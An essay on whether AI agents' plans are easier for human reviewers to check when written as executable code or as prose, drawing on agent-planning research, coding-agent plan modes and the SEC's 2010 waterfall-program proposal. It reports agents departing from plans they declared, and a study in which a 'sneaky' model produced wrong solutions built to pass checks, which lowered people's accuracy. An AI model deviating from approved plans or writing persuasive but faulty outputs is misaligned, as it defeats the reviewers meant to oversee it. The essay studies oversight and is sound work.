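# Whether executable code makes AI agent plans more legible than prose

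## What a reviewer has to learn from an agent's plan

Plan review is a form of human oversight in which an AI agent proposes a plan and a reviewer approves, rejects or questions it before the agent acts. The plan can be prose or a program that a computer will run exactly as written. Code has a reputation for being precise and checkable, but it can also be long and dense, and many of the people who must approve it do not program. Which form is better for reviewers depends on what they need to find out.

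There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but most uses of the term describe a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists these features. An agent is usually built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. Developers add instructions, a memory and tools. The tools let the model's output change things outside the model, by writing to a database, sending a message or making a payment.

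A plan describes the actions an agent proposes to take, and the agent submits it before acting. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of methods for checking such plans, formally defines a plan as a finite sequence $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where each action $a_i$ comes from the agent's set of tools and is paired with a state $s_i$, the state of affairs just before that action. This definition fits a fixed list of steps, but many plans also contain conditions ("if the file already exists, stop"). A plan with conditions represents multiple possible sequences, one for each way the conditions can turn out. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow up to 1,024 sequences, and a reviewer who approves the plan approves all of them.

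The reason to review a plan before the agent acts is that some effects are permanent. Dantas and colleagues mention unauthorised payments and wrong medication advice. They add that language models produce plans by statistical pattern matching, so a plan can read fluently and still put steps in a dangerous order, or combine steps that look harmless individually but do great damage together. An overseer could instead approve each action as it comes up. However, in submissions to a US government consultation, cited in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* companion report on agent risks, Perplexity and Anthropic both warn of approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without looking. Approving one plan is less tiring than approving forty separate steps, but the reviewer has to decide before anyone knows what the agent will run into.

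### Separating the plan from the action

Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave a general argument in 2023 for keeping the writing of a plan apart from judging it and carrying it out. He contrasted two pictures of advanced AI. In the older one, a single agent holds its own goals, forms plans internally, perhaps in secret, and acts on them. In his alternative, the open agency model, the work goes through several hands:

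1. People state a goal as a prompt, and generative models produce many different plans for it. Most of these go straight into the bin.
2. Other systems, independent of the ones that wrote the plans, compare and criticise them.
3. After a plan has won approval, task-specific agents carry it out in small increments, within budgets and schedules.
4. Further systems monitor the results, and the plan changes in the light of them.

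Drexler had large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he noted that the pattern also fits travel planning, where the bounded task is making the reservations. The division is between roles, and the same model can fill all of them under different prompts, so the scheme does not depend on keeping any system weak or narrow.

People still set the goal and make the choice. In a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, Drexler wrote that "choice is a human function, supported by AI-enabled evaluation and explanation." He argued that the stakes of any one proposal should be limited and its execution gradual, so that people can use models that mostly do what was intended but occasionally make serious mistakes. The models can therefore be imperfect, but the person choosing has a difficult job, because the choice is meaningful only if they can tell a good plan from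 a bad one.

Drexler wrote that downstream systems must be able to interpret a plan as actions, that humans may be able to do so "with caveats", and that badly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. In a later comment, he argued that plans are at least basically interpretable because they call for concrete actions. He also conceded that using the forms of human language does not guarantee understanding, and he thought it unwise to rely on AI systems to explain messages that people cannot read themselves. That concern applies directly to code, which many reviewers understand only through an AI-written explanation.

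A reader's reply to *the open agency model* raised a harder objection, that if safety rests on human gatekeeping, somebody should first use the methods of safety science and reliability engineering to analyse how likely the gatekeeping is to help. The objection is sound, and the essay contains no data to answer it. But we can measure how reliable gatekeepers are by giving them bad plans and counting how many they stop.

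### Prose plan, code plan and summary

When an agent acts on a prose plan, it has to interpret the plan, and its interpretation may differ from the reviewer's earlier one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents keep to their own plans. Three mid-sized open models each wrote a plan for every task, then were given that plan back and worked in an ordinary loop, looking at the latest result and picking the next action. A rule-based checker counted the plan as kept if every step it could score appeared in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. On three benchmarks, covering simulated household tasks, web navigation and software repair, the agents kept to the plan in 12 to 45% of runs, depending on model and benchmark (the abstract gives 22 to 45%, which omits the lowest value in the results). On a fourth,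 WebArena, another set of web tasks, the range was 42 to 68%. On the web benchmark Mind2Web, agents kept to plans of four or five steps in 25 to 39% of runs, but to plans of more than ten steps in only 4 to 11%.

These figures need careful interpretation because an agent that departs from its plan may have learnt something on the way, larger models may follow their plans more consistently, and no human approved the plans in the experiment. But if agents also depart from plans that a person has approved, a reviewer can understand every sentence of a plan and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

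A code plan is a program that a computer runs as written once the reviewer has approved it. The rules of the programming language fix what each line does, so the agent can't reinterpret the plan as it runs. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, want to turn partly specified human purposes into "inspectable artifacts that bind execution". A code plan binds execution except where a line hands a decision back to a language model. Whether it is inspectable depends on who is reviewing it. Oota and colleagues have some evidence that binding execution need not reduce performance. When they built the declared structure into the software that ran the agent, success rose from 48 to 92% on the household benchmark and from 36 to 44% on software repair. A model still chose the individual actions, so this was only partly a code plan.

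A summary is a prose account of a code plan, usually written by the model that wrote the code. It looks like a prose plan, but the computer does not run it, and an error in it affects only what the reviewer believes. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, shows users such summaries when it asks them to approve a complicated command. In IMDA's one-line example, the program `mysqldump` copies out a database, a second program, `gzip`, compresses the copy, and a `>` sign sends the result to a file named after the database and the day's date.

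According to the accompanying explanation, the agent will make a full backup of the database, compress it and save it with today's date in the filename. The user will have to enter a password, and the agent will not modify the database. All of this is correct, and someone who has never seen a command line can follow it.

### The questions a review has to answer

A fault is anything in a plan that should lead the reviewer to reject or change it. To check a plan for faults, the reviewer needs answers to seven questions.

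- What will the agent do? This includes whatever its actions set off in other systems.
- To what will it do it? The right action on the wrong database is a fault.
- Under which conditions? In a plan that deletes unused accounts, nearly everything turns on the test for "unused".
- In what order? Dantas and colleagues give the example that a system must establish who is asking before it hands over data.
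- What happens when a step fails? The agent may stop, try again or carry on with the work half finished.
- Which effects are irreversible? IMDA names permanent deletion, messages sent and payments made, and recommends human approval for all of them. It is easy to move a meeting and hard to get out of a contract.
- Does all this serve the purpose for which somebody asked for it?

The explanation of the backup command covers the list unevenly. It describes well what the agent will do and to what, but it leaves out failure and irreversible effects, and the command has problems with both. With the usual settings, the `>` sign empties any existing file of the same name before the copying starts, so a second backup on the same day erases the first. If the second one then fails, for instance because of a mistyped password, no usable backup from that day is left, and the shell still reports success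 as long as the compression step ends normally. This hardly matters to a user who makes one backup a day, but someone who made a backup in the morning, before a risky change, would lose it by making another in the afternoon.

Unlike the other questions, the question about purpose requires a reviewer to compare the plan with something outside it. IMDA warns that an agent may misread the user's intent and produce a plan that cannot achieve the task or that contradicts what the user wanted. Software can do part of this comparison when someone has written the requirements in a formal language. Dantas and colleagues describe the check as deciding whether $\pi \models \varphi$, that is, whether the plan $\pi$ satisfies a stated property $\varphi$. But somebody has to state $\varphi$ correctly first. On one benchmark in their survey, language models that translated ordinary language into PDDL, a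 standard notation for planning problems, got the meaning right in only 25 to 34% of cases. Even a flawless check against the wrong requirement doesn't show whether the plan serves the user's purpose, so for now a person has to make this part of the judgement.

### Legibility as a measurement

The *Singapore Consensus 2026* defines legibility as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making in terms accessible to those who deploy it, operate it, use it or are affected by it. This is a reasonable goal for designers, but it is hard to test, because the same text may be accessible to an operator and opaque to a customer, and the definition doesn't specify what the reader can do after reading. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from the similar idea of reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". They measured it by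 how accurately people under time pressure judged whether a model's solutions were correct.

The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues also shows why a reader's impression of clarity is not enough. They trained a model in two roles, a "helpful" one that produced correct solutions a smaller checking model would accept, and a "sneaky" one that produced wrong solutions it would also accept. During training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Text that is good at winning acceptance can therefore make readers worse at judging it. Drexler's advice to reject badly explained plans is sensible, but it favours any well-explained plan, including a bad one.

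Legibility is how well a given reviewer can tell from a plan, in the time available, what will happen and whether it is acceptable. The same plan can be legible to one reviewer and not to another. IMDA notes that people who have an agent write software for them may lack the expertise to judge whether it is robust, while an experienced engineer may have no trouble judging the same program. Time also matters, because a plan whose fault takes an hour to find is illegible to a reviewer who has three minutes.

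The definition covers three separate abilities: recalling what a plan says, predicting what it will do in a particular situation, and finding a fault in it. Someone who has read the explanation of the backup command can repeat that the file name will contain the date. Predicting that a second run on the same day will overwrite the morning's copy takes more understanding, and recognizing this as a fault also requires knowing that the morning's copy was worth keeping. But some faults take less understanding to find. A reviewer may spot the wrong database name at a glance without knowing how the rest of the command works. So a good score on a comprehension quiz is weak evidence that the same person would have stopped a bad plan.

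Approval depends most directly on finding faults, and the usual measure of that is the detection rate:

$$D(f, r, t) = \frac{\text{faulty plans in which reviewers find the fault}}{\text{faulty plans shown to them}}$$

Here $f$ is the form of the plan, $r$ is the kind of reviewer and $t$ is the time allowed. The rate means little without a count of the sound plans rejected, because a reviewer who rejects every plan lets no fault through. An experiment that measures both can show which form helps each kind of reviewer catch more faults. It would compare a prose plan, a code plan alone and a code plan with a summary. A fair comparison puts the same fault into each form, but this is not always possible. A programming slip may have no counterpart in prose, and a prose plan may pass the most careful review and still go wrong later because the agent interprets it differently from the reviewer.

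## Choosing between prose and code

A company wants to clear out customer accounts that nobody uses, and it gives the job to an agent that can reach the customer database and send email. The agent submits a prose plan of one sentence:

> Warn the owners of accounts that have been inactive for a year, then delete the accounts.

Most managers would understand this at once, and many would approve it. The agent could also have submitted a code plan for the same job, in the programming language Python:

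```python
from datetime import datetime, timedelta
from accounts import all_accounts, send_warning, delete_account

cutoff = datetime.now() - timedelta(days=365)
for account in all_accounts():
    if account.last_login is None or account.last_login < cutoff:
        try:
            send_warning(account.email)
        except Exception:
            pass
        delete_account(account.id)
```

The first two lines load functions from Python's date tools and from `accounts`, a library that the company's programmers wrote. The next line sets a cut-off exactly 365 days ago. The program then goes through all the accounts. If an account has no recorded login (`None`), or its last login came before the cut-off, the program tries to email the owner a warning. The words `except Exception: pass` make Python ignore any error in sending the email. The last line deletes the account.

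### Six questions the sentence leaves open

The prose plan leaves six decisions to whoever carries it out, and the program specifies five of them.

| Open question in the prose plan | Answer in the code plan |
|---|---|
| What counts as activity? | A login and nothing else |
| How long is a year? | 365 days, counted back from the moment the program runs |
| What happens to accounts with a blank login date? | They count as inactive |
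| What happens if a warning fails? | The program deletes the account anyway |
| How long do owners have to respond? | No time at all |
| Can the company restore a deleted account? | It depends on `delete_account`, whose code is in the library |

Counting a year as 365 days is harmless, since it's off by at most one day, when the period includes 29 February. The other answers could do real damage. A customer who uses the service daily may still have an old login date, because their phone app has stayed signed in for two years. Someone who signed up this morning and hasn't logged in yet has a blank date, so they would lose the account today. Owners whose email address no longer works get no warning, and the rest can't act on theirs because the program deletes the account a moment after sending it.

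None of this contradicts the prose plan, which specifies a warning and then a deletion. An agent working from that plan would have to make the same five decisions, and might make better ones, such as waiting thirty days. But it would make them after the approval, so the reviewer wouldn't see them.

The sixth question is the most serious, and the ten lines don't contain the answer. One version of `delete_account` might write today's date in a column marked "deleted", so that the account disappears from the website but support staff can restore it. Another might erase the record and every order, message and file attached to it. The line in the plan would look the same either way. To find out which it is, a reviewer has to read the library's code and perhaps the database settings. A summary of the program could easily leave this detail out.

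A program is only as explicit as the functions it calls. If the company's library had a function called `purge_inactive_accounts`, the code plan could be a single call to it. That plan would run, but a reviewer would learn less from it than from the prose.

### The case for code

The main argument for code is that it has one meaning. If two reviewers disagree about whether the condition after `if` covers blank dates, they can settle it by the rules of Python. They have no such rules for the prose phrase "inactive for a year". But reviewers can still misread code, and one who overlooks `is None or` gets no benefit from the code's precision.

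Code also closes most of the gap between the approved plan and the agent's actions, since the agent doesn't interpret the plan again as it acts. Two smaller gaps remain. If someone changes the library between approval and the run, the same ten lines do something different. `datetime.now()` also reads the clock when the program runs, so if a manager approves the plan on Friday and starts it on Monday, it will also delete accounts that passed the cutoff over the weekend.

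Both problems are easy to fix. The approval can name an exact version of the library, and the plan can contain a fixed date instead of a call to the clock. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that writes, changes and runs software with some independence), enforces a similar rule for one type of script. According to Anthropic's documentation, the script gets an error if it tries to read the current time or draw a random number, so that a second run of an unchanged script repeats the same calls. If the script needs a date, someone has to supply it from outside.

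The third advantage is that people can try a program out before it touches anything real. For the account plan, a tester could make up a few accounts and replace `send_warning` and `delete_account` with stand-ins that only note whom they would have warned or deleted. The stand-in for email is essential if the tester uses a copy of the real data, because the copy contains real addresses. Suppose the test runs on 1 June 2026 with five invented customers, and the email stand-in reports an error for Dev's address:

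| Customer | Last login | Circumstances | Warned | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 May 2026 | Regular user | No | No |
| Ben | 14 February 2025 | Has moved to a competitor | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Blank | Signed up yesterday | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | 2 January 2025 | Email address no longer works | No | Yes |
| Eve | 20 March 2025 | Uses the phone app daily without a new login | Yes | Yes |

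A manager who has never read Python can see that Chloe and Eve should not be in the last column, and that Dev's case needs some thought. The test replaces a question about the text with one about customers, which the manager is well placed to answer.

But the test can expose a fault only if the data include a case that triggers it. Without someone like Chloe in the list, the tester would miss the problem with blank dates. A full copy of the real data would include odd cases that nobody thought of, but the output might be thousands of names long. The test also can't show whether deletion is permanent, because a stand-in replaced `delete_account`. To check that, the tester would have to run the real function on a copied database and then try to restore Ben.

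A tester could also have an agent carry out the prose plan on a copy of the data. But the agent would interpret the sentence again when working on the real data, and it might decide differently about Chloe the second time. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for a prose plan than for a program.

### The case for prose

The program deletes each account immediately after sending the warning, and Python runs it without error. A person who reads the prose plan knows that a warning is meant to give the owner a chance to object, because that purpose is part of what "warn" means. In the program, `send_warning` is just a label, and the computer would do exactly the same thing if the function were called `f7`.

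Prose can also state purposes and priorities outright. The agent might have begun its plan like this:

> We want to stop storing personal data for people who no longer use the service. Nobody should lose anything they still want, so if in doubt, keep the account.

These two sentences contain no procedure, but a reviewer can use them to settle most of the open questions. Accounts with blank dates should stay, a failed warning should stop the deletion, and owners need time to reply. The sentences also show that keeping a useful account matters more than removing every dead one. A reviewer might even conclude that deletion is the wrong method and that removing names and addresses would be enough. Nobody could work any of this out from the ten lines of code, which would look the same if the company wanted to save money on storage.

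A programmer could paste the two sentences into the program as a comment, a note for human readers that Python ignores. This is worth doing, but the program could still delete the account on the line directly below a comment that reads "if there is doubt, keep it".

Prose is usually shorter as well. However, the one-sentence plan is short partly because it leaves so much open, and prose can be as explicit as the program if the writer takes the trouble:

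> Delete every account that has no login date or whose last login was more than 365 days ago. Email the owner a warning first, then delete the account immediately, even if the email fails.

The fault is easy to see in this version, even for someone who doesn't know Python. So part of code's apparent advantage over prose is the advantage of an explicit plan over a vague one. An explicit prose plan still doesn't bind the agent the way a program binds a computer, and it is harder to test reliably. If the agent supplied this paragraph alongside the program, it would be a summary, and the reviewer would have to trust that it was accurate.

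### How well people follow written instructions

Prose leaves things out because writers expect readers to fill the gaps from shared knowledge. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) measured how well this works between people. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

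In the experiment, one participant, the describer, saw the example pairs and wrote instructions in ordinary English. These covered what to expect in the starting grid, how large the finished grid should be, and what to do. Another participant, the builder, saw only the instructions and a new starting grid, and had to draw the result. The researchers had each describer solve the puzzle too, and passed on instructions only from those who succeeded. Describers could also read earlier instructions for the same puzzle that had passed this check. The analysis covered 323 people, recruited online, who earned a small bonus for each success.

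For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one description enabled a builder to draw the right grid, so ordinary language can convey nearly all of these procedures. On average, however, builders succeeded only about 50% of the time. That rate is closer to what someone relying on a single prose plan could expect, and it is not reassuring, because the describers had shown that they understood the puzzles. Some of the failures may be due to careless builders, and instructions for moving coloured squares are an unusual kind of prose. The describers improved with practice but the builders did not. Acquaviva and colleagues suggest that this was because builders had no control over the quality of the instructions they received.

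The team then labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions by what each phrase did. Direct commands made up only part of the text. Framing phrases, which tell the reader what kind of thing to look for, and validation phrases, which describe how a correct result should look, were about as common. The writers also often restated a step in other words. Acquaviva and colleagues concluded that the writers expected their commands to be ambiguous and added the rest to narrow the possible readings.

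Both kinds of phrase would help with the account plan. A framing phrase might make clear that the job concerns customers only, although staff accounts are in the same table. A validation phrase might be "this should remove about 200 accounts, so stop if the list is much longer". The validation phrase would help a reviewer, who may know roughly how many customers have become inactive. It is also easy to turn into code, since one added line could count the accounts due for deletion and halt the program if there are more than 300.

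The researchers also tried using software to turn the descriptions into programs. The best system solved 22 of 183 test puzzles when it had the example grids as well as the text, and no system solved more than one from the text alone. These results are from 2021 and are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the reason for them still matters when turning prose into a code plan. The systems treated each phrase as a step in the program, so they misread the framing and validation phrases, which aren't steps. Dropping those phrases avoids this mistake, but the resulting program lacks the information that helped readers know what to expect.

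### Why agents write code

Developers had agents write code for reasons that have little to do with reviewers. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) introduced CodeAct, an early and influential version of this approach. Until then, most agents called their tools one at a time, through short pieces of text in a fixed format. In CodeAct, the agent writes a piece of Python, sees the result of running it, and writes the next piece. A single loop can apply the same tools to a hundred files, while the older method needs separate calls for each file.

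On 82 tasks that required several tools, CodeAct had the highest or joint-highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models compared. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, solved 74% of the tasks with code and 54% with text commands, and it needed an average of 5.5 rounds with code instead of 7.7. The models are long out of date, but the idea spread. The agent writes this code piece by piece as it learns from the results, so, unlike with a code plan, nobody can approve a complete program at the start.

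Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) also recommends that agents call their tools through code. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to outside systems. The article describes gains mostly in speed and cost, and doesn't claim that people find the code easier to check. In one example, the agent processes 2,000 tokens (the units of text that models work with) instead of 150,000. Data can also pass between systems without going through the model, which helps with privacy. The article warns that running code written by an agent requires a secure environment, with limits and monitoring.

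Two papers claim that plans written in pseudocode, text that looks like a program but doesn't have to run, are interpretable. In *CodePlan*, Wen, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small language models on more than two million examples to outline each answer in pseudocode. Average scores on 13 sets of reasoning problems rose by 25% relative to the same training without plans. The paper describes the plans as interpretable and human-readable. In *CodeAgents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had models exchange plans, tool calls and error reports as pseudocode, and called the result "cohesive, interpretable, and verifiable".

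Neither team reports a test with human readers. Wen and colleagues measured the quality of the models' answers, and Yang and colleagues measured task success, tokens and cost. The evidence for interpretability in the *CodePlan* paper is a tick in a table comparing planning methods, and plans in ordinary language get the same tick. People who work on formal methods, the mathematical checking of software, often make similar claims without testing them.

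Some measurements in *CodePlan* suggest why code suits the models. Wen and colleagues compared how well a model predicted each kind of plan, and how well it then predicted the answer given that plan. They used negative log-likelihood, on which lower is better. The model predicted code plans better than prose plans (0.237 against 0.351), but it predicted answers very slightly better from prose plans (0.337 against 0.347 for code). The benefit of code therefore came almost entirely from the plans being easier to generate. They suggest that code represents complex reasoning in a more structured and precise way, and that models have seen far more code than prose plans in training. Neither reason applies to a reviewer who has read very little code.

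One of the paper's examples shows how easily a fault in a code-like plan can get past a reader. Someone asks the model how many times the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a passage. The model's plan splits the passage into sentences and adds one to a word's count for each sentence that contains it. Wen and colleagues present this as a correct plan that the model then failed to follow. But the passage's first sentence names the Amazon twice, and the plan as written would count it once. It would also match "you" inside "young". A single example proves little, and perhaps Wen and colleagues read the pseudocode loosely, as an outline of the idea, but they are experts in the field and the plan is only about a dozen lines long.

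Pseudocode also lacks code's strongest advantage. If a model has to interpret the plan when it acts, its actions can differ from what the reviewer approved as much as they could with a prose plan, even though pseudocode looks exact. The multi-agent version of CodeAgents partly avoids this problem because the planning model turns its pseudocode into working Python before anything runs, but a reviewer would then need to see the Python.

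Yang and colleagues also tried adding English comments to their plans. In a simulated household, the success rate rose from 46% to 56%, but the higher figure varied by about 11 points over five runs, so the gain may be chance. On 100 questions that required facts from several documents, the comments made a difference of one question. Even if comments do help, that shows only that a model benefits from some prose among the code. Yang and colleagues say that comments improve interpretability, but they didn't measure that either.

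### What reviewers get to see

Most coding agents now offer a planning step, and the plan is usually a document for people to read. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) described a mode in which its Copilot agent asks the user about scope and design, then shows a plan in a separate panel before writing any code. The stated aim is to catch misunderstandings early. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describes a design document with the scope of the work, the key decisions and the reasons for them. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and skipping it for obvious fixes and jobs with one clear path. That is reasonable advice, but a job such as deleting old accounts can seem to have one clear path even though someone must decide what to do with accounts that have blank login dates.

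The most detailed instructions for prose plans are in OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a guide to long tasks for its coding agent Codex. A plan should open with its purpose, stated as what a user will be able to do afterwards. It should be in plain prose, define every technical term, and include everything a complete novice would need to carry it out. It should also resolve any ambiguities and explain why it resolved them that way. Steps should be safe to repeat, and destructive steps should have a backup or another way to undo them.

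An agent that followed these rules could not have submitted the one-sentence plan. It would have had to define "inactive", choose a waiting period and explain how to restore an account deleted by mistake, which covers the question that the Python program leaves to its library. The plan would also be longer, because OpenAI's template has twelve sections. The novice in the guide also has to do the work, and a plan complete enough to follow may be tiring to review. OpenAI reports that a very similar set of instructions kept Codex working for more than seven hours from a single prompt. This suggests that the agent could use such plans, but it doesn't show whether people find the faults in them.

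The guide also deliberately widens the gap between approval and action. Once work begins, the agent should resolve ambiguities itself, continue without asking what to do next, and revise the plan as it makes discoveries. It must log each decision and the reason for it, which helps anyone who later wants to know why the plan changed. But if a task has irreversible steps, the person who approved the first version may learn of a change too late, so it makes sense to require new approval before any irreversible step that wasn't in the original plan.

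Anthropic has gone further towards code. Its *A harness for every task* (2 June 2026) announced that Claude Code had gained "dynamic workflows" the week before. In a workflow, the Claude model writes a JavaScript program that directs many subagents, further copies of the model that each do part of the job. According to the documentation, a workflow "moves the plan into code", because the program holds the loops, conditions and intermediate results that Claude would otherwise manage turn by turn. The documentation recommends workflows for tasks that need more agents than one conversation can coordinate, and for users who want a program they can read and run again.

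Before a workflow starts, users of the command-line version normally see a list of its planned phases and can run it, cancel it or view the script. The desktop app shows an approval card with the workflow's name, its phases and a warning about token use. So even when the plan is a program, the reviewer first sees a short description in words, and sees the code only on request. Some settings skip the approval prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends an automatic mode in which, according to the documentation, a classifier can approve the launch in place of a person. The subagents' own actions still go through the usual permission checks.

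The script is also only partly a code plan. It fixes how many subagents start, in what order, and what happens to their results, but the instruction to each subagent is prose that a language model has to interpret. If the account clean-up ran as a workflow, a reviewer could read the script to check that every warning goes out thirty days before any deletion. But if the script told each subagent to "delete this account if it is inactive", "inactive" would again be undefined, and the subagents might interpret it differently from one account to the next.

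## The SEC's 2010 proposal to have securities issuers file a Python program

After the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) proposed that companies issuing asset-backed securities file part of the terms as a Python program, alongside the usual description in English. Investors, issuers, software vendors and programmers commented on the proposal, and many of their arguments also apply to an agent's plan.

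An asset-backed security gives its owner a share of the payments on a pool of loans, such as mortgages or car loans. The securities come in classes, and a set of rules called the waterfall determines how much of the borrowers' money goes to each class, and in what order. Suppose that this month class A is due $60, class B $25 and class C $15, and that the waterfall pays A first, then B, then C:

| Class | Due | Receives if borrowers pay $100 | Receives if borrowers pay $70 |
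|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| B | $25 | $25 | $10 |
| C | $15 | $15 | $0 |

Real waterfalls have many more rules. They may put money aside in a reserve account, or switch between paying the classes in order and paying them in proportion. Suppose a waterfall pays the classes in proportion until losses exceed 5% of the pool, and in order after that. With $70 to distribute, class A would receive $42 before the switch and $60 after it. If losses are 6% before the sale of repossessed homes and 4% afterwards, class A's payment depends on which figure "losses" refers to.

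### What the SEC proposed

Professional investors usually value these securities by simulation. They generate many possible futures, with different interest rates, defaults and early repayments, then pass the resulting cash through the waterfall to see what each class receives. They need the waterfall as code to do this, but issuers only had to publish it in English. According to the SEC, investors who wanted a program had to find the rules in the legal documents, turn them into algorithms and write the code, and often couldn't finish before they had to decide whether to buy. Some would make mistakes. The SEC thought that small institutions had the most trouble, and that the difficulty encouraged investors to rely on credit rating agencies.

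Under the proposal, most issuers would file the waterfall as Python source code, which investors could download and run. The program would have to accept the user's assumptions about the future and a file of data on the individual loans, then calculate the amount and date of every payment to every class until the securities matured. A material change to the program before the sale would require a new filing and another wait of five business days, much as a change to an agent's plan might require a new approval.

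Issuers would also supply sample inputs and expected outputs so investors could confirm the program was working. An agent could do the same with a plan written in code. But if the author has misunderstood the rules, the program and the sample outputs will probably contain the same mistake. Investors would learn more by entering their own assumptions.

### Support for the program

The RMA Securitization Risk Roundtable, a group of risk professionals, gave the strongest support for code in its *Response to Waterfall Computer Program* (2010). It argued that a program, together with the definition of its language, completely and unambiguously describes the flow of money. It said investors would no longer have to search the documents for the English rules and translate them.

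The investment companies Vanguard and MetLife also backed the proposal, according to American Banker's *Bridging Waterfall Gap Between Issuers and Investors Faces Big Hurdles*. A Vanguard manager said that an accurate program from the issuer could reduce the errors outsiders make when they translate the prose.

Even the roundtable distinguished being unambiguous from being easy to understand. In the same letter, it said that a simple declarative description of the waterfall would be more useful to investors because they would understand it more easily. Such a description states the waterfall's structure instead of the steps for computing it. When the SEC asked whether every line of code should carry an explanatory comment, the roundtable thought this would be confusing and preferred a short description at the start of each function.

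### One clause in both forms

Intex, a company that sells software for modelling these securities, tried to show that prose was clearer. Cheng (2015) recorded the company's visit to the SEC in *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc* and attached its handouts. One handout, headed "Which is more transparent?", set a clause from a prospectus beside a Python version. The clause, about fifty words long, required that five classes of notes receive principal in order, each until its balance reaches zero. The Python took 21 lines, most of them crowded with brackets and abbreviations.

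Intex had a commercial interest in the answer, and it picked a simple clause and a long-winded program. A programmer could write the same basic rule in four lines:

```python
for name in ["A", "M1", "M2", "B1", "B2"]:
    payment = min(cash, balance[name])
    balance[name] -= payment
    cash -= payment
```

The program goes through the classes in order. It pays each class the smaller of the remaining cash and that class's remaining balance, then subtracts the payment from both. Someone who knows Python might well find this as clear as the clause, but most other readers would still prefer the English.

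The handout's two excerpts also differ in content. The prose defines the amount available for these payments, but the Python receives it from elsewhere as `distrib_amt`. The Python also records a shortfall if there isn't enough cash to pay what is due, which the quoted clause doesn't mention. The missing pieces may be elsewhere in the prospectus and the full program.

### Objections to Python

Baldwin (2010), a computer security professional, supported the general idea in *Comments regarding File Number S7-08-10* but preferred Perl to Python because he thought it had more users and a better collection of shared code. He agreed with the roundtable that the SEC should allow only one language, so that readers would have only one to learn. Issuers objected that nobody in their industry used Python. This was a weak reason to reject it permanently, and within a few years the data company Bloomberg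 had added Python-based modelling of these securities to its product.

Some computer scientists objected that Python had no precise mathematical definition. In practice, a program's meaning depended on the standard interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, and the interpreter's developers kept changing it. The computer scientists suggested using a language designed for mathematical proofs about programs. That would make the waterfall easier to verify, but fewer investors would be able to read it. The roundtable's answer was to require one exact version of Python, 3.1.2, for five or ten years. Fixing the version doesn't give Python a mathematical definition, but it is probably enough for a program that mostly adds, subtracts and compares amounts of money.

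Important rules can also be in the libraries a program calls, where readers of the program can't see them, as with `delete_account` in the account plan. The roundtable proposed that each filing contain all the code needed to compute the payments and nothing else. If the issuer used a library, it would have to copy the relevant functions into the filing. This works well for a waterfall, which is almost all arithmetic. An agent's plan that sends email or changes a database depends on far larger systems, and including all their code would make the plan unreadable.

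The last technical objection was about safety. The SEC banned executable code from its filing system but thought Python was acceptable because an interpreter runs the source text directly. The roundtable pointed out that a Python program can still alter files, send data over the internet and start other programs, and that the SEC's definition of executable code covered scripts. The roundtable also suggested that issuers avoid all commands that access files or networks. Baldwin recommended that investors never run the programs on a computer with live financial data. A reviewer who runs an agent's code plan to understand it should take the same precaution.

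### Cost, liability and completeness

Issuers and investors in the American Securitization Forum, an industry association, couldn't agree on the program, so the association's *Supplemental Comment Letter* (2010) set out their views separately. Investors supported the program, while issuers wanted the SEC to abandon it and questioned whether the market would survive if the SEC went ahead.

The issuers' main worry was that, if the program was part of the prospectus, they might be legally liable for its results under any assumptions an investor chose to enter. Vanguard replied that issuers should be responsible for the accuracy of the model but not for specific outcomes. A larger fall in house prices than an investor assumed, for example, doesn't make the program inaccurate. JPMorgan Chase suggested, as a compromise, that issuers file only the payment rules and that investors use other software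 to forecast borrowers' payments.

That compromise would also have made the code much shorter. Software vendors in the forum estimated that a model of one deal typically had between a few hundred and several thousand lines, while the software that forecasts payments from the loans could have more than half a million. Nobody could review half a million lines before deciding whether to invest, though a programmer with some patience can read a few hundred.

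Issuers also argued that existing models were useful because they left out unlikely events. They wrote that a program covering every contingency would be "a map as big as the city it seeks to depict". But the contract must already cover these contingencies, because somebody has to know whom to pay when they occur. Some investors even questioned whether deals too complicated to model should take place at all. Still, the issuers were right that a complete program can be harder to understand, because it can bury its most important rules among rare exceptions. Issuers also pointed out that some pools, such as those backed by credit card debt, change constantly. Investors accepted that programs for such pools would need extra assumptions and regular updates.

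The SEC estimated that, once an issuer had set up its systems, each new deal would take two more hours of work. Ryan Bubb, a law professor whom Intex paid to write a critique, found it hard to see how anyone could write, test and correct such a program in two hours. His criticism seems fair. A language model could now write a first version in minutes, but people would still have to check it against the contract. Issuers of car-loan securities had already warned that checking by lawyers, auditors and programmers would add significantly to the cost.

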